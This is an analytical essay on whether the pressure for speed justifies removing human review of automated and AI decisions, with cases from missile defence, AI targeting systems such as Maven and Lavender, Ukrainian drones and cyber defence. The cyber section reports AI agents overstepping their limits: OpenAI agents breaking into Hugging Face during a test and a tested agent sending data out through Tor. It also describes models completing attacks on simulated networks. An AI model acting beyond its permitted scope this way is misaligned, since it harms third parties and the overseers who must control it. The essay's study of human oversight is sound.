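The benefit of speed also seems to depend on the industry. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) compared biotechnology companies, hospitals and textile makers, and found that faster decisions were associated with better results only in biotechnology, the fastest-changing of the three. Companies can also keep making quick decisions after speed stops helping them. Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning, in *The Speed Trap* (2002), followed an internet start-up whose quick decisions made further quick decisions seem increasingly necessary. The company eventually failed.

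Even if their findings are correct, these studies offer little support for removing human review. "Fast" decisions in Eisenhardt's sample took weeks or longer, which is ample time for several people to check an AI system's recommendation.

### Being first to market

Research on first-mover advantage is closer to the worry about development speed, because it concerns whether a company gains by entering a market before its rivals. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery (1988) listed three main ways a pioneer might gain. It can build a technological lead, take scarce assets such as patents or good locations, and win customers who later find it hard to switch. Followers have advantages too, since they can copy the pioneer's work and avoid its mistakes.

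Pioneers did very well in early studies. William Robinson and Claes Fornell (1985) found that among 371 established consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. But their data covered only businesses that had survived. It also relied on companies to report whether they were pioneers, and a successful company may come to believe that it was first even if it wasn't.

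Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1993) tried to avoid both problems by using historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer's market share was 10%. The companies that led each market during its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and only 8% of them failed. That comparison is biased in favor of the later entrants, because Golder and Tellis selected ones that had already done well. The figures for the pioneers don't have this bias, and they give little support to the idea that being first is an advantage.

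An AI company can't use these averages to estimate how much it would lose from a three-week delay. Disposable nappies had been on sale for decades before Pampers arrived, whereas AI products replace each other within months. A short delay does less harm when customers can switch easily, because those who leave can come back. A lead would be worth much more if it helped a company build its next system sooner, but none of these studies could observe that effect.

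### Does a faster machine also orient better?

An invented example illustrates when speed should beat judgement. A person takes ten minutes to decide and is right 90% of the time, while a machine decides almost at once and is right 70% of the time. The situation may change at any moment, and a decision that arrives after it has changed has no effect. If the situation lasts L minutes on average, the chance that it still holds when the person decides is e^(−10/L). If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the person does better when (0.9 − 0.1c) × e^(−10/L) is greater than 0.7 − 0.3c.

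| Cost of a wrong action, compared with the gain from a right one | The person does better if the situation lasts longer, on average, than |
|---|---|
| None | 40 minutes |
| Equal | 14 minutes |
| Twice as large | 5 minutes |

If a mistake does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right action does good, the machine is worse than doing nothing, however fast it is. Speed helps when situations are short and mistakes do little harm. If the machine were also right 90% of the time, it would win at every value of L.

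Whether a faster system is right often enough to win depends on the task. In August 2020 a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, so the program had much less observing and orienting to do. A missile-defence system has a similar advantage, since physics limits what an incoming missile can do and engineers can test the system against thousands of simulated attacks.

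Strategy offers few repeated trials to learn from, and opponents try to act in ways the training data doesn't cover. In a 2022 article on automating the OODA loop, Johnson argued that AI could not reliably take over the human role in understanding the strategic environment, and that the spread of AI would make human involvement there more important. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so his general conclusion needs rechecking task by task. People also sometimes do this work badly, as the French high command showed. But it is still hard to test whether a machine understands the enemy, because a commander may only find out in a war, whereas measuring how fast it decides takes an afternoon.

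Boyd's remedy for slow decisions was to let junior people make more of them. He wanted commanders to state their goal and let subordinates choose how to achieve it, which works if they have trained together and trust each other. "Machines don't fight wars," he told the Marines; people do, using their minds. Delegation challenges the second condition, that nobody can speed up human review, although it can't bring a person's reaction time down to milliseconds.

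Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that any arrangement of people will be fast enough. In a war with masses of uncrewed sensors and weapons, they argue, each human delay makes the next decision more out of date, and the delays compound. People who can't slow the system down will approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without scrutiny, or change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them, which would leave human control mostly nominal.

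That is a convincing account of what happens to a reviewer with too much to review, but a less convincing argument for abandoning review. A backlog of unapproved actions is a military problem only if carrying them out sooner would help win the war. American forces in Vietnam had plenty of firepower and superb logistics. In Boyd's view, they lost because they didn't understand their enemy, themselves or the kind of war they were fighting, and approving each strike faster would not have given them that understanding.

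## Weapons and targeting in use: what removes the human

Armed forces already use machines that take over part of the decision to fire, and people lose their say in it for different reasons. A gunner on a warship may have too little time to approve a shot. An officer may have days to check the targets for an air campaign, but there may be a thousand of them. A Ukrainian drone pilot can choose a target carefully and then lose the radio link to the drone. Only the gunner's problem is reaction time, though military writers often attribute all three to the speed of modern war.

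### A missile coming over the horizon

Some anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. If the radar is h₁ metres above the water and the missile is h₂ metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 27.6 km. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 290 metres per second, covers this distance in about 95 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of sound, takes about 32 seconds.

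The crew has less time than that, because the defence also takes time to work. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile while it is still 8 km away, the ship's interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and its radar and computers need 8 seconds to confirm a detection.

| Seconds available | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Until the missile hits the ship | 95 | 32 |
| Until the missile is 8 km away | 68 | 23 |
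| After subtracting the interceptor's flight | 56 | 12 |
| After also subtracting the time to confirm the track | 48 | 4 |

A trained officer has 48 seconds to respond to one of the slower missiles, enough to study the screen, ask a question and decide. If six arrive together, the officer has 8 seconds for each. A single fast missile allows 4 seconds, too few for any real judgement.

A navy can give a ship's crew more time by keeping a radar aircraft in the air nearby. At 3,000 metres, the aircraft would detect the same missile about 235 km away, which gives the crew more than four and a half minutes even at the higher speed. But keeping an aircraft up around the clock is expensive, and the crew can't get any more time once a missile has come over the ship's own horizon.

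### Rules chosen before the attack

A ship's last defence is often a close-in gun such as Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980. In automatic mode, Phalanx uses its own radar to search for approaching objects and measure their speed and course. It fires at those that fit preset criteria and tracks its own shells to correct its aim. If the gun opens fire at 2 km and has to destroy the missile before it comes within 500 metres, it has about five seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the faster one.

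Nobody can review a shot in two seconds, so people set rules for firing in advance instead of approving each target. They choose when to switch on automatic mode, in which directions the gun may fire, and how an object must be moving to count as a threat. They can also order the gun to stop. Setting rules in advance works fairly well at sea, because few harmless things fly low and fast straight at a warship, and the gun reaches only a small area around the ship.

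According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the American directive on autonomy in weapons permits "operator-supervised" weapons to select and attack targets themselves in time-critical defence, especially when an enemy tries to overwhelm a base or ship with numbers.

Crews can make mistakes by leaving an automatic defense system off or by leaving it on. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not put the ship's Phalanx in automatic mode. In February 1991, as an Iraqi missile approached, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, metal strips meant to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. The crew of the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile with an interceptor. They still had time to respond because the missile was slower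 than sound.

The rule can also be wrong. In March 2003 the software of an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising that type of missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew could have held their fire, but they had little time and their screen showed the aircraft as a missile.

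### A thousand targets in a day

American staff used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and puts together strike plans. Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir built into the system, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

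American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some of the speed came from automating clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems (quoted in Lyngaas 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Automating that work doesn't take any judgement away from people.

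A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each because review can begin before a war and many people can work at once. Forty teams sharing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have almost an hour for each. Unlike the time available to a ship's crew, the time for each target depends on how many targets commanders want to hit and how many reviewers they assign.

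Speed can still matter in an air campaign. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away, and a large first strike may destroy weapons before the enemy can use them. Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said AI tools helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. But the need for speed applies to strikes on launchers much more than to strikes on buildings.

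On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Military Times cites reports that American staff had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence. Former military officials blamed the people who fed Maven stale data, not the AI. The Pentagon had not yet told Congress whether Maven had selected the school or whether a person had checked the target.

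*Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, quotes a Bloomberg investigation into the preparations. According to Bloomberg, staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and did in days the checks that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

A slower review might not have saved the school, since the record had apparently been out of date for years, including long periods when nobody was in a hurry. But the school had its own website, so a reviewer with time to look could have found the mistake. The United States and Israel chose when to strike first, so they largely set the deadline for that review.

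### Approval without judgement

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. That description fits an officer who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds as well as one who studies it for an hour. Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they can use AI.

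Witnesses raised this problem on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. One of them, Anna Mysyshyn, argued that an approval button doesn't prove that a person is in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Better evidence of control would include how long reviewers spend on each target, what they can see besides the recommendation, and how often they refuse. A legal justification drafted by the same system that ranked the target isn't an independent check. A low refusal rate is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the recommendations are good or that reviewers have stopped reading them. A commander could tell the difference by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. There should be many errors to catch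 in real use too, since Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy.

Hill and Gerras, the Army War College professors, expect some overloaded reviewers to hide the fact that they can't keep up. They compare these reviewers to two women in the sitcom *I Love Lucy* who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt gets too fast, they stuff unwrapped chocolates into their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got past them and orders the belt to speed up. In the same way, a commander who sees an empty queue may conclude that the reviewers can handle more targets.

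Changing the software's settings also clears a backlog, but it can cause errors elsewhere because the system's parts depend closely on one another. The people who designed the review may not know that anyone has altered the review.

Hill and Gerras quote Israelis who used Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval. Another said that 36,000 more targets were waiting. These individual accounts describe the kind of deference that Hill and Gerras predict, but they don't show how reviewers usually behave.

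One person spending 20 seconds on each target could review 36,000 targets in 200 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 6,000 hours, or 30 eight-hour days for a team of 25. Some targets would escape in that time, particularly people who moved around, but that is very different from losing a ship. An army with the resources to attack 36,000 targets can probably provide 25 reviewers.

Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. That is more plausible when the enemy sets the pace, as in a missile attack, than in a planned air campaign, where the commanders who receive targeting recommendations can slow the pace themselves.

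### Ukraine: broken links and missing soldiers

In Ukraine, an AI platform called Avengers searches drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. It feeds Delta, a command system that supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to a Ukrainian claim reported by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Avengers doesn't fire weapons itself, and The Cipher Brief reports that people still validate the targets and decide which ones justify using scarce ammunition. But it also warns that exhausted staff may approve whatever they see, the same danger as with Maven.

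Jamming is a stronger reason than speed for letting drones act alone. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs about 17 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is plenty of time for a pilot to steer it. But most attack drones send video to a pilot and receive commands by radio, and a jammer near the target can break the link. The drone then has to finish the attack by itself or miss.

Developers have responded with software that keeps a drone on the target its pilot chose. The pilot still makes the decision but can't change it after the link fails. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones can also increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. One Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, can search for preset kinds of military target without human confirmation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il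 Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*.

Both armies also fly drones controlled through kilometres of thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot steer until impact. That both armies accept these drawbacks to keep a pilot in control suggests that human decisions aren't simply too slow for this war.

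Troop losses add to the pressure. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days. Front-line units have 50–60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%.

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield. He first wants to let them control drones from anywhere in the country, which protects them while still leaving them to make the decisions. In late 2025, remotely controlled armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, with soldiers reloading them every 48 hours. Fedorov ultimately wants full autonomy.

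Remote control makes operators safer, but it doesn't reduce the number Ukraine needs. An army short of people will want each operator to supervise several drones. If those drones all need decisions in the same minute, the operator will have too little time for each, like a ship's officer facing six missiles.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without human approval for each one, and this is also mainly a response to the number of drones. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than nine minutes to cover 28 km. A person has ample time to approve intercepting one such drone, but may not have time to approve hundreds in one night.

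Autonomy also has practical limits. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Software can also fail. In May 2026, at least one Ukrainian drone hit an oil site in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid mentions Russian jamming as a possible explanation. According to The Cipher Brief, full autonomy is still rare, and most systems use software for navigation, collision avoidance or the final approach.

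The pressure on Ukraine still comes from its enemy and may leave a commander no good alternative, but it doesn't depend on Russia deciding faster. A slow army with good jammers would create much the same pressure.

### American and British rules in 2026

The United States has never required a person to approve every shot. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, from January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). It also sets out how officials review a proposed weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision clarified the review process but imposed no major new limits.

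The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes much AI-assisted targeting. As the Federation of American Scientists quoted it in 2012, such a weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." Maven recommends targets but leaves the attack to people, so it falls outside the definition no matter how little time they spend on each recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

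In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the text. The doctrine describes current practice as a human starting each action. It envisages systems in which AI starts the action and a human monitors it, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine justifies this by competitive necessity, on the grounds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems.

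This passage is in a new chapter on the future of targeting and does not permit any particular weapon. The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

On 5 June President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Coverage of the hearing on 16 September still treated the 2023 version as current, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued a revision between then and early December.

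Congress has considered firmer rules. A Senate version of the defence bill for 2027 would legally require human judgment and some of the testing in the directive, but it would not define that judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. That would cover systems such as Maven.

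The Pentagon doesn't always follow its existing guidance, even when a missile's short flight time isn't the cause. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

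The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo describes the command's mission mainly as building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Hegseth's complaint that war was changing faster than "the process to support it" was about development speed. Neither the mission description nor the complaint gives a reason for taking a person out of a particular decision.

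British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules in February 2026. Semafor reports that in late May officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that one told the Financial Times "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said in an interview reported by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Βρετανία*, 2026) that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because opponents would not accept the same limits. He added that this did not contradict official policy.

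An opponent's lack of scruples isn't enough to justify removing human review. If Russia stops reviewing its attacks on buildings, British officers have just as long as before to review theirs. They lose time only when the enemy's weapons force them to respond sooner, as a fast missile does.

Carns was speaking for a government whose prime minister was replaced that summer. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham became prime minister and Wes Streeting defence secretary. Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that the new government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI, but that doesn't mean it has dropped the requirement. In November, Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the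 ministry can't properly judge whether the errors that review prevents justify the delay.

### When the enemy sets the deadline

These cases differ mainly in what limits human judgement and in who could restore it.

| Case | What limits human judgement | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast missile near a ship | Seconds until impact | Earlier detection |
| Mass drone attack | Many arrivals at once | More crews |
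| Attack drone under jamming | A broken radio link | A cable or a link that resists jamming |
| Planned strikes on fixed sites | Many targets for each reviewer | More reviewers, fewer targets or a later start |

The competitive-necessity argument still fits defence against fast missiles best. A defender that can't find more crews can have just as little choice in a mass drone attack. Even then, people can decide where the machines operate and what they may attack.

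A jammed drone has to act without its operator even when there is no contest of speed, so it is a poor model for competition between AI companies. A rival can't normally cut the connection between a company and its own AI system. The shortage of operators is a closer match, because companies also want each employee to supervise more machines, though usually to save money.

Planned strikes on fixed sites are the weakest example of speed pressure eroding human oversight, yet they may involve the greatest loss of judgement. The Pentagon could still truthfully say that a human is always in the loop even if the average review fell from an hour to 20 seconds.

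## Cyber defence: automated response to automated attack

Robert Work had computer networks in mind as well as missiles when he made his 2015 exception for attacks at machine speed. Defending a network is partly like battle, because the attacker is hostile and often fast, but the defender is usually a company or a hospital. The defender can also undo many of its own responses, for example by reconnecting a laptop it wrongly disconnected, whereas a navy can't undo an interceptor's hit on an airliner.

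### How fast attackers and defenders are

Security companies produce most of the figures on attackers' speed, and they sell more when attackers look fast. The figures are still useful once it is clear what each one measures.

The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of security researchers, measures the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. According to a May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the mean fell to one year around 2021, one month in 2025 and one day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

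Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploit from the release of a patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean at minus seven days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 figure as 63 days. The mean is now negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before the patch comes out.

Even when the mean is negative, defenders may have time to patch some flaws before attackers exploit them. Suppose attackers exploit six flaws 20 days before the patch and four others 12.5 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, yet prompt patching would protect against four of the ten. Approving patches faster wouldn't help against the other six, because no patch exists when those attacks begin.

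CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software that detects and stops intrusions, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder entering a network and reaching a second machine. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The handover is now almost instant because the group that breaks in installs its partner's tools at the same time. The partner can use them whenever it likes, so the 22 seconds isn't a deadline for the defender. It also found that intruders had spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, so those intruders weren't relying on speed to succeed.

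Defenders are slow to patch flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) says that Qualys, which sells tools for managing such flaws, contributed more than a billion patching records to the research.

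AI explains less of this than some press releases suggest. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with shrinking the time to exploit known flaws from months to "mere hours". But the incidents it covers end in October 2025, before the most capable attack models appeared, and Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

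### What AI attackers can do

The best public evidence on newer models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, often before release. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026, every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. These figures measure how hard a task a model can complete, not how quickly it attacks.

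AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and AISI didn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms.

In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a cyber range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for the same model, probably for a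 single run.

These attacks were cheap and needed no human help, but they were slow by the standards of missile defence. A security team might notice something in fifteen hours, but Zero Energy had no such team, though it did have automatic protection on its computers. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' own defences, and a router mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better setup or a larger budget could improve them.

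Low cost may matter more than speed. A hundred runs at the median price would cost $16,800. A monitoring service that could easily follow one intruder for 15 hours might fail if a hundred of its customers had intruders on the same day.

So far the models seem to have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra separate hacking exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% success at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evasion, up from 51%. Astra also did not successfully attack any of Irregular's fully hardened targets.

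Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise sees no evidence in AISI's tests that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his warning that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

### From alert to recovery

A company can automate some steps of its response to an intrusion much more safely than others. The table gives a typical division of labour.

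| Step | Who usually acts | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detect suspicious activity | Software | Dismiss the false alarm |
| Triage, or sort alerts by urgency | Software, with people judging unclear cases | Reopen the alert |
| Isolate a machine | Software for ordinary computers, people for critical ones | Reconnect it |
| Block an account | Software in clear cases | Reactivate it |
| Patch the flaw | Software on most personal devices, people on important servers | Remove the patch, if the machine still starts |
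| Restore from backup | People | Often impossible if newer data is gone |

Isolating a machine shows most clearly why reversibility matters. Suppose software raises an alert four minutes after a break-in, the alert waits 20 minutes in a queue, and an analyst needs ten minutes to study it. The analyst decides 34 minutes after the break-in, five minutes later than the average breakout. If the software isolates the machine when it raises the alert, the analyst can still take ten minutes and, if nothing is wrong, reconnect the machine after an employee has lost half an hour of work.

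The company still has human review, but only after the action. The analyst's deadline now depends on how long the employee can manage without a laptop, rather than on the attacker's speed. Microsoft's Defender already works roughly like this. When it detects an attack in progress with high confidence, it can contain a device or disable an account by itself, and an administrator can reverse either step. Even so, software that takes four minutes to detect a break-in would be too late for a 27-second breakout.

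The consequences of an automated defensive action have to be reversible, as well as the command itself. Staff can reconnect a hospital server with a click, but they can't undo any harm to a patient whose doctors had no access to test results for an hour. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action in medical, industrial and public-sector systems can be as disruptive as the attack. He was responding to an NCSC proposal, which he broadly supports, for AI agents that find weaknesses and defend networks in real time.

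Automatic responses can also help an attacker. If a system blocks any account after several wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out the whole security team by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Defensive agents also make mistakes. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an agent that changed a simulated company's passwords and blocked thousands of attempts to guess them, but made a configuration error while doing so. Alias Robotics sells such agents, so it had little reason to invent the error.

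Recovery is slower because someone has to work out which backup dates from before the break-in. Restoring too recent a copy brings the intruder back, and restoring too old a copy loses work. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now go after backups and the systems that manage them, so that victims have to pay or rebuild. Every other decision becomes riskier when a company is less able to undo damage. A backup that nobody can alter, stored apart from the main network, therefore gives people more time to think than a faster approval process would.

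### Counterattack

Automating a strike back at the attacker's computer is much harder to justify. Attackers commonly work through machines they have taken over, so the apparent source of an attack may be a computer at a clinic or a university. A company that disconnects its own laptop by mistake harms its own staff and can reconnect it, but if it disables the clinic's server, it harms people who never accepted the risk and can't switch the server back on. American law generally forbids private companies from breaking into other people's computers, even to stop an attack.

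In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired that the US National Security Agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could counterattack automatically. He objected that an attacker in one country could disguise an attack as coming from another, so the United States might counterattack a Russian hospital, for example. It isn't publicly known whether the agency ever used such a program.

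Even slow, lawful action against attackers can harm outsiders. In 2014, an American court let Microsoft take control of more than 20 web domains from No-IP, an internet company whose service criminals were abusing. Lawyers and a judge were involved, but Microsoft didn't foresee that a technical error would also cut off legitimate users. No-IP put the number of affected customers at 1.8 million.

An AI agent might also go beyond the target it was given. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Later that month, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving one of its own testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI traced this to an agent it was testing with open internet access. Staff began their review within minutes, which is fast for people, but the data was already leaving the system.

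### Automatic repair in contests and real networks

The Pentagon's DARPA held the first big contest between automatic defenders in August 2016. Seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair their own copies and attack those of the other teams, without human help. A team lost points if its repair slowed or broke a program, and installing a repair took the program offline for a round. Teams therefore had a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired. The winner, ForAllSecure's Mayhem system, earned $2 million and then came last in a hacking tournament against human teams.

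DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used language models and real open-source software. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million.

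The 2025 final tested only repair, because nobody was attacking the software. It showed that automated systems can write a patch without waiting for a programmer. The software's owner still has to check whether the patch breaks anything else and then install it, and neither contest tested whether companies would do that promptly.

Governments have since used newer models on their own systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws across government. In a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its research platform, AISI found a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that high benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real systems, so these results are more useful than another test score. But all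 of this work looked for weaknesses in advance, so people had time to check what the AI found. Fixing flaws early also reduces the number of emergencies in which somebody has to decide within minutes.

### A safeguard and a handicap

The May 2026 article in The Cipher Brief argues for removing some human review. AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret an attack to almost nothing, but the response still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An adversary may not accept that limit. Against such an adversary, the article argues, human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

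It adds that review can slow the defender without protecting it, because reviewers who can't check the machine's work approve it anyway. One of the article's examples is the Israeli use of Lavender in Gaza. Another, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" for American government cloud systems. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain the systems and hired escorts in the United States to enter the changes for them. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering, so they weren't much of a check.

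The article recommends that defenders either slow or narrow the work until people can actually review it, or admit that the system is autonomous and design controls for that. It also recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and for effects that stay within one system and effects that spread beyond it. It doesn't conclude that people should be removed from every decision.

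This is sensible, but the article's main example from cyber defence is weak. In it, an adversary works out how to exploit a flaw within minutes while a proposed patch waits for a person to approve it. Most organisations patch far too slowly for that wait to matter. If a reviewer spends a day on a patch that takes 43 days to install, removing the reviewer saves one day. Verizon attributes the longer delays to the growing number of flaws, and the work includes finding every affected machine and choosing a time to restart it. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, and for those that do, an hour's review would be a much larger part of the delay.

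### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon security software. The file was supposed to help Falcon detect a new attack technique, but it made Falcon look for a 21st value where the software supplied only 20. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

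Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines, because many crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand from many of them, and it took about ten days to get roughly 99% of the affected software running again. The update had broken the channel CrowdStrike would have used to reverse it, even though an update like this is easy to reverse in theory.

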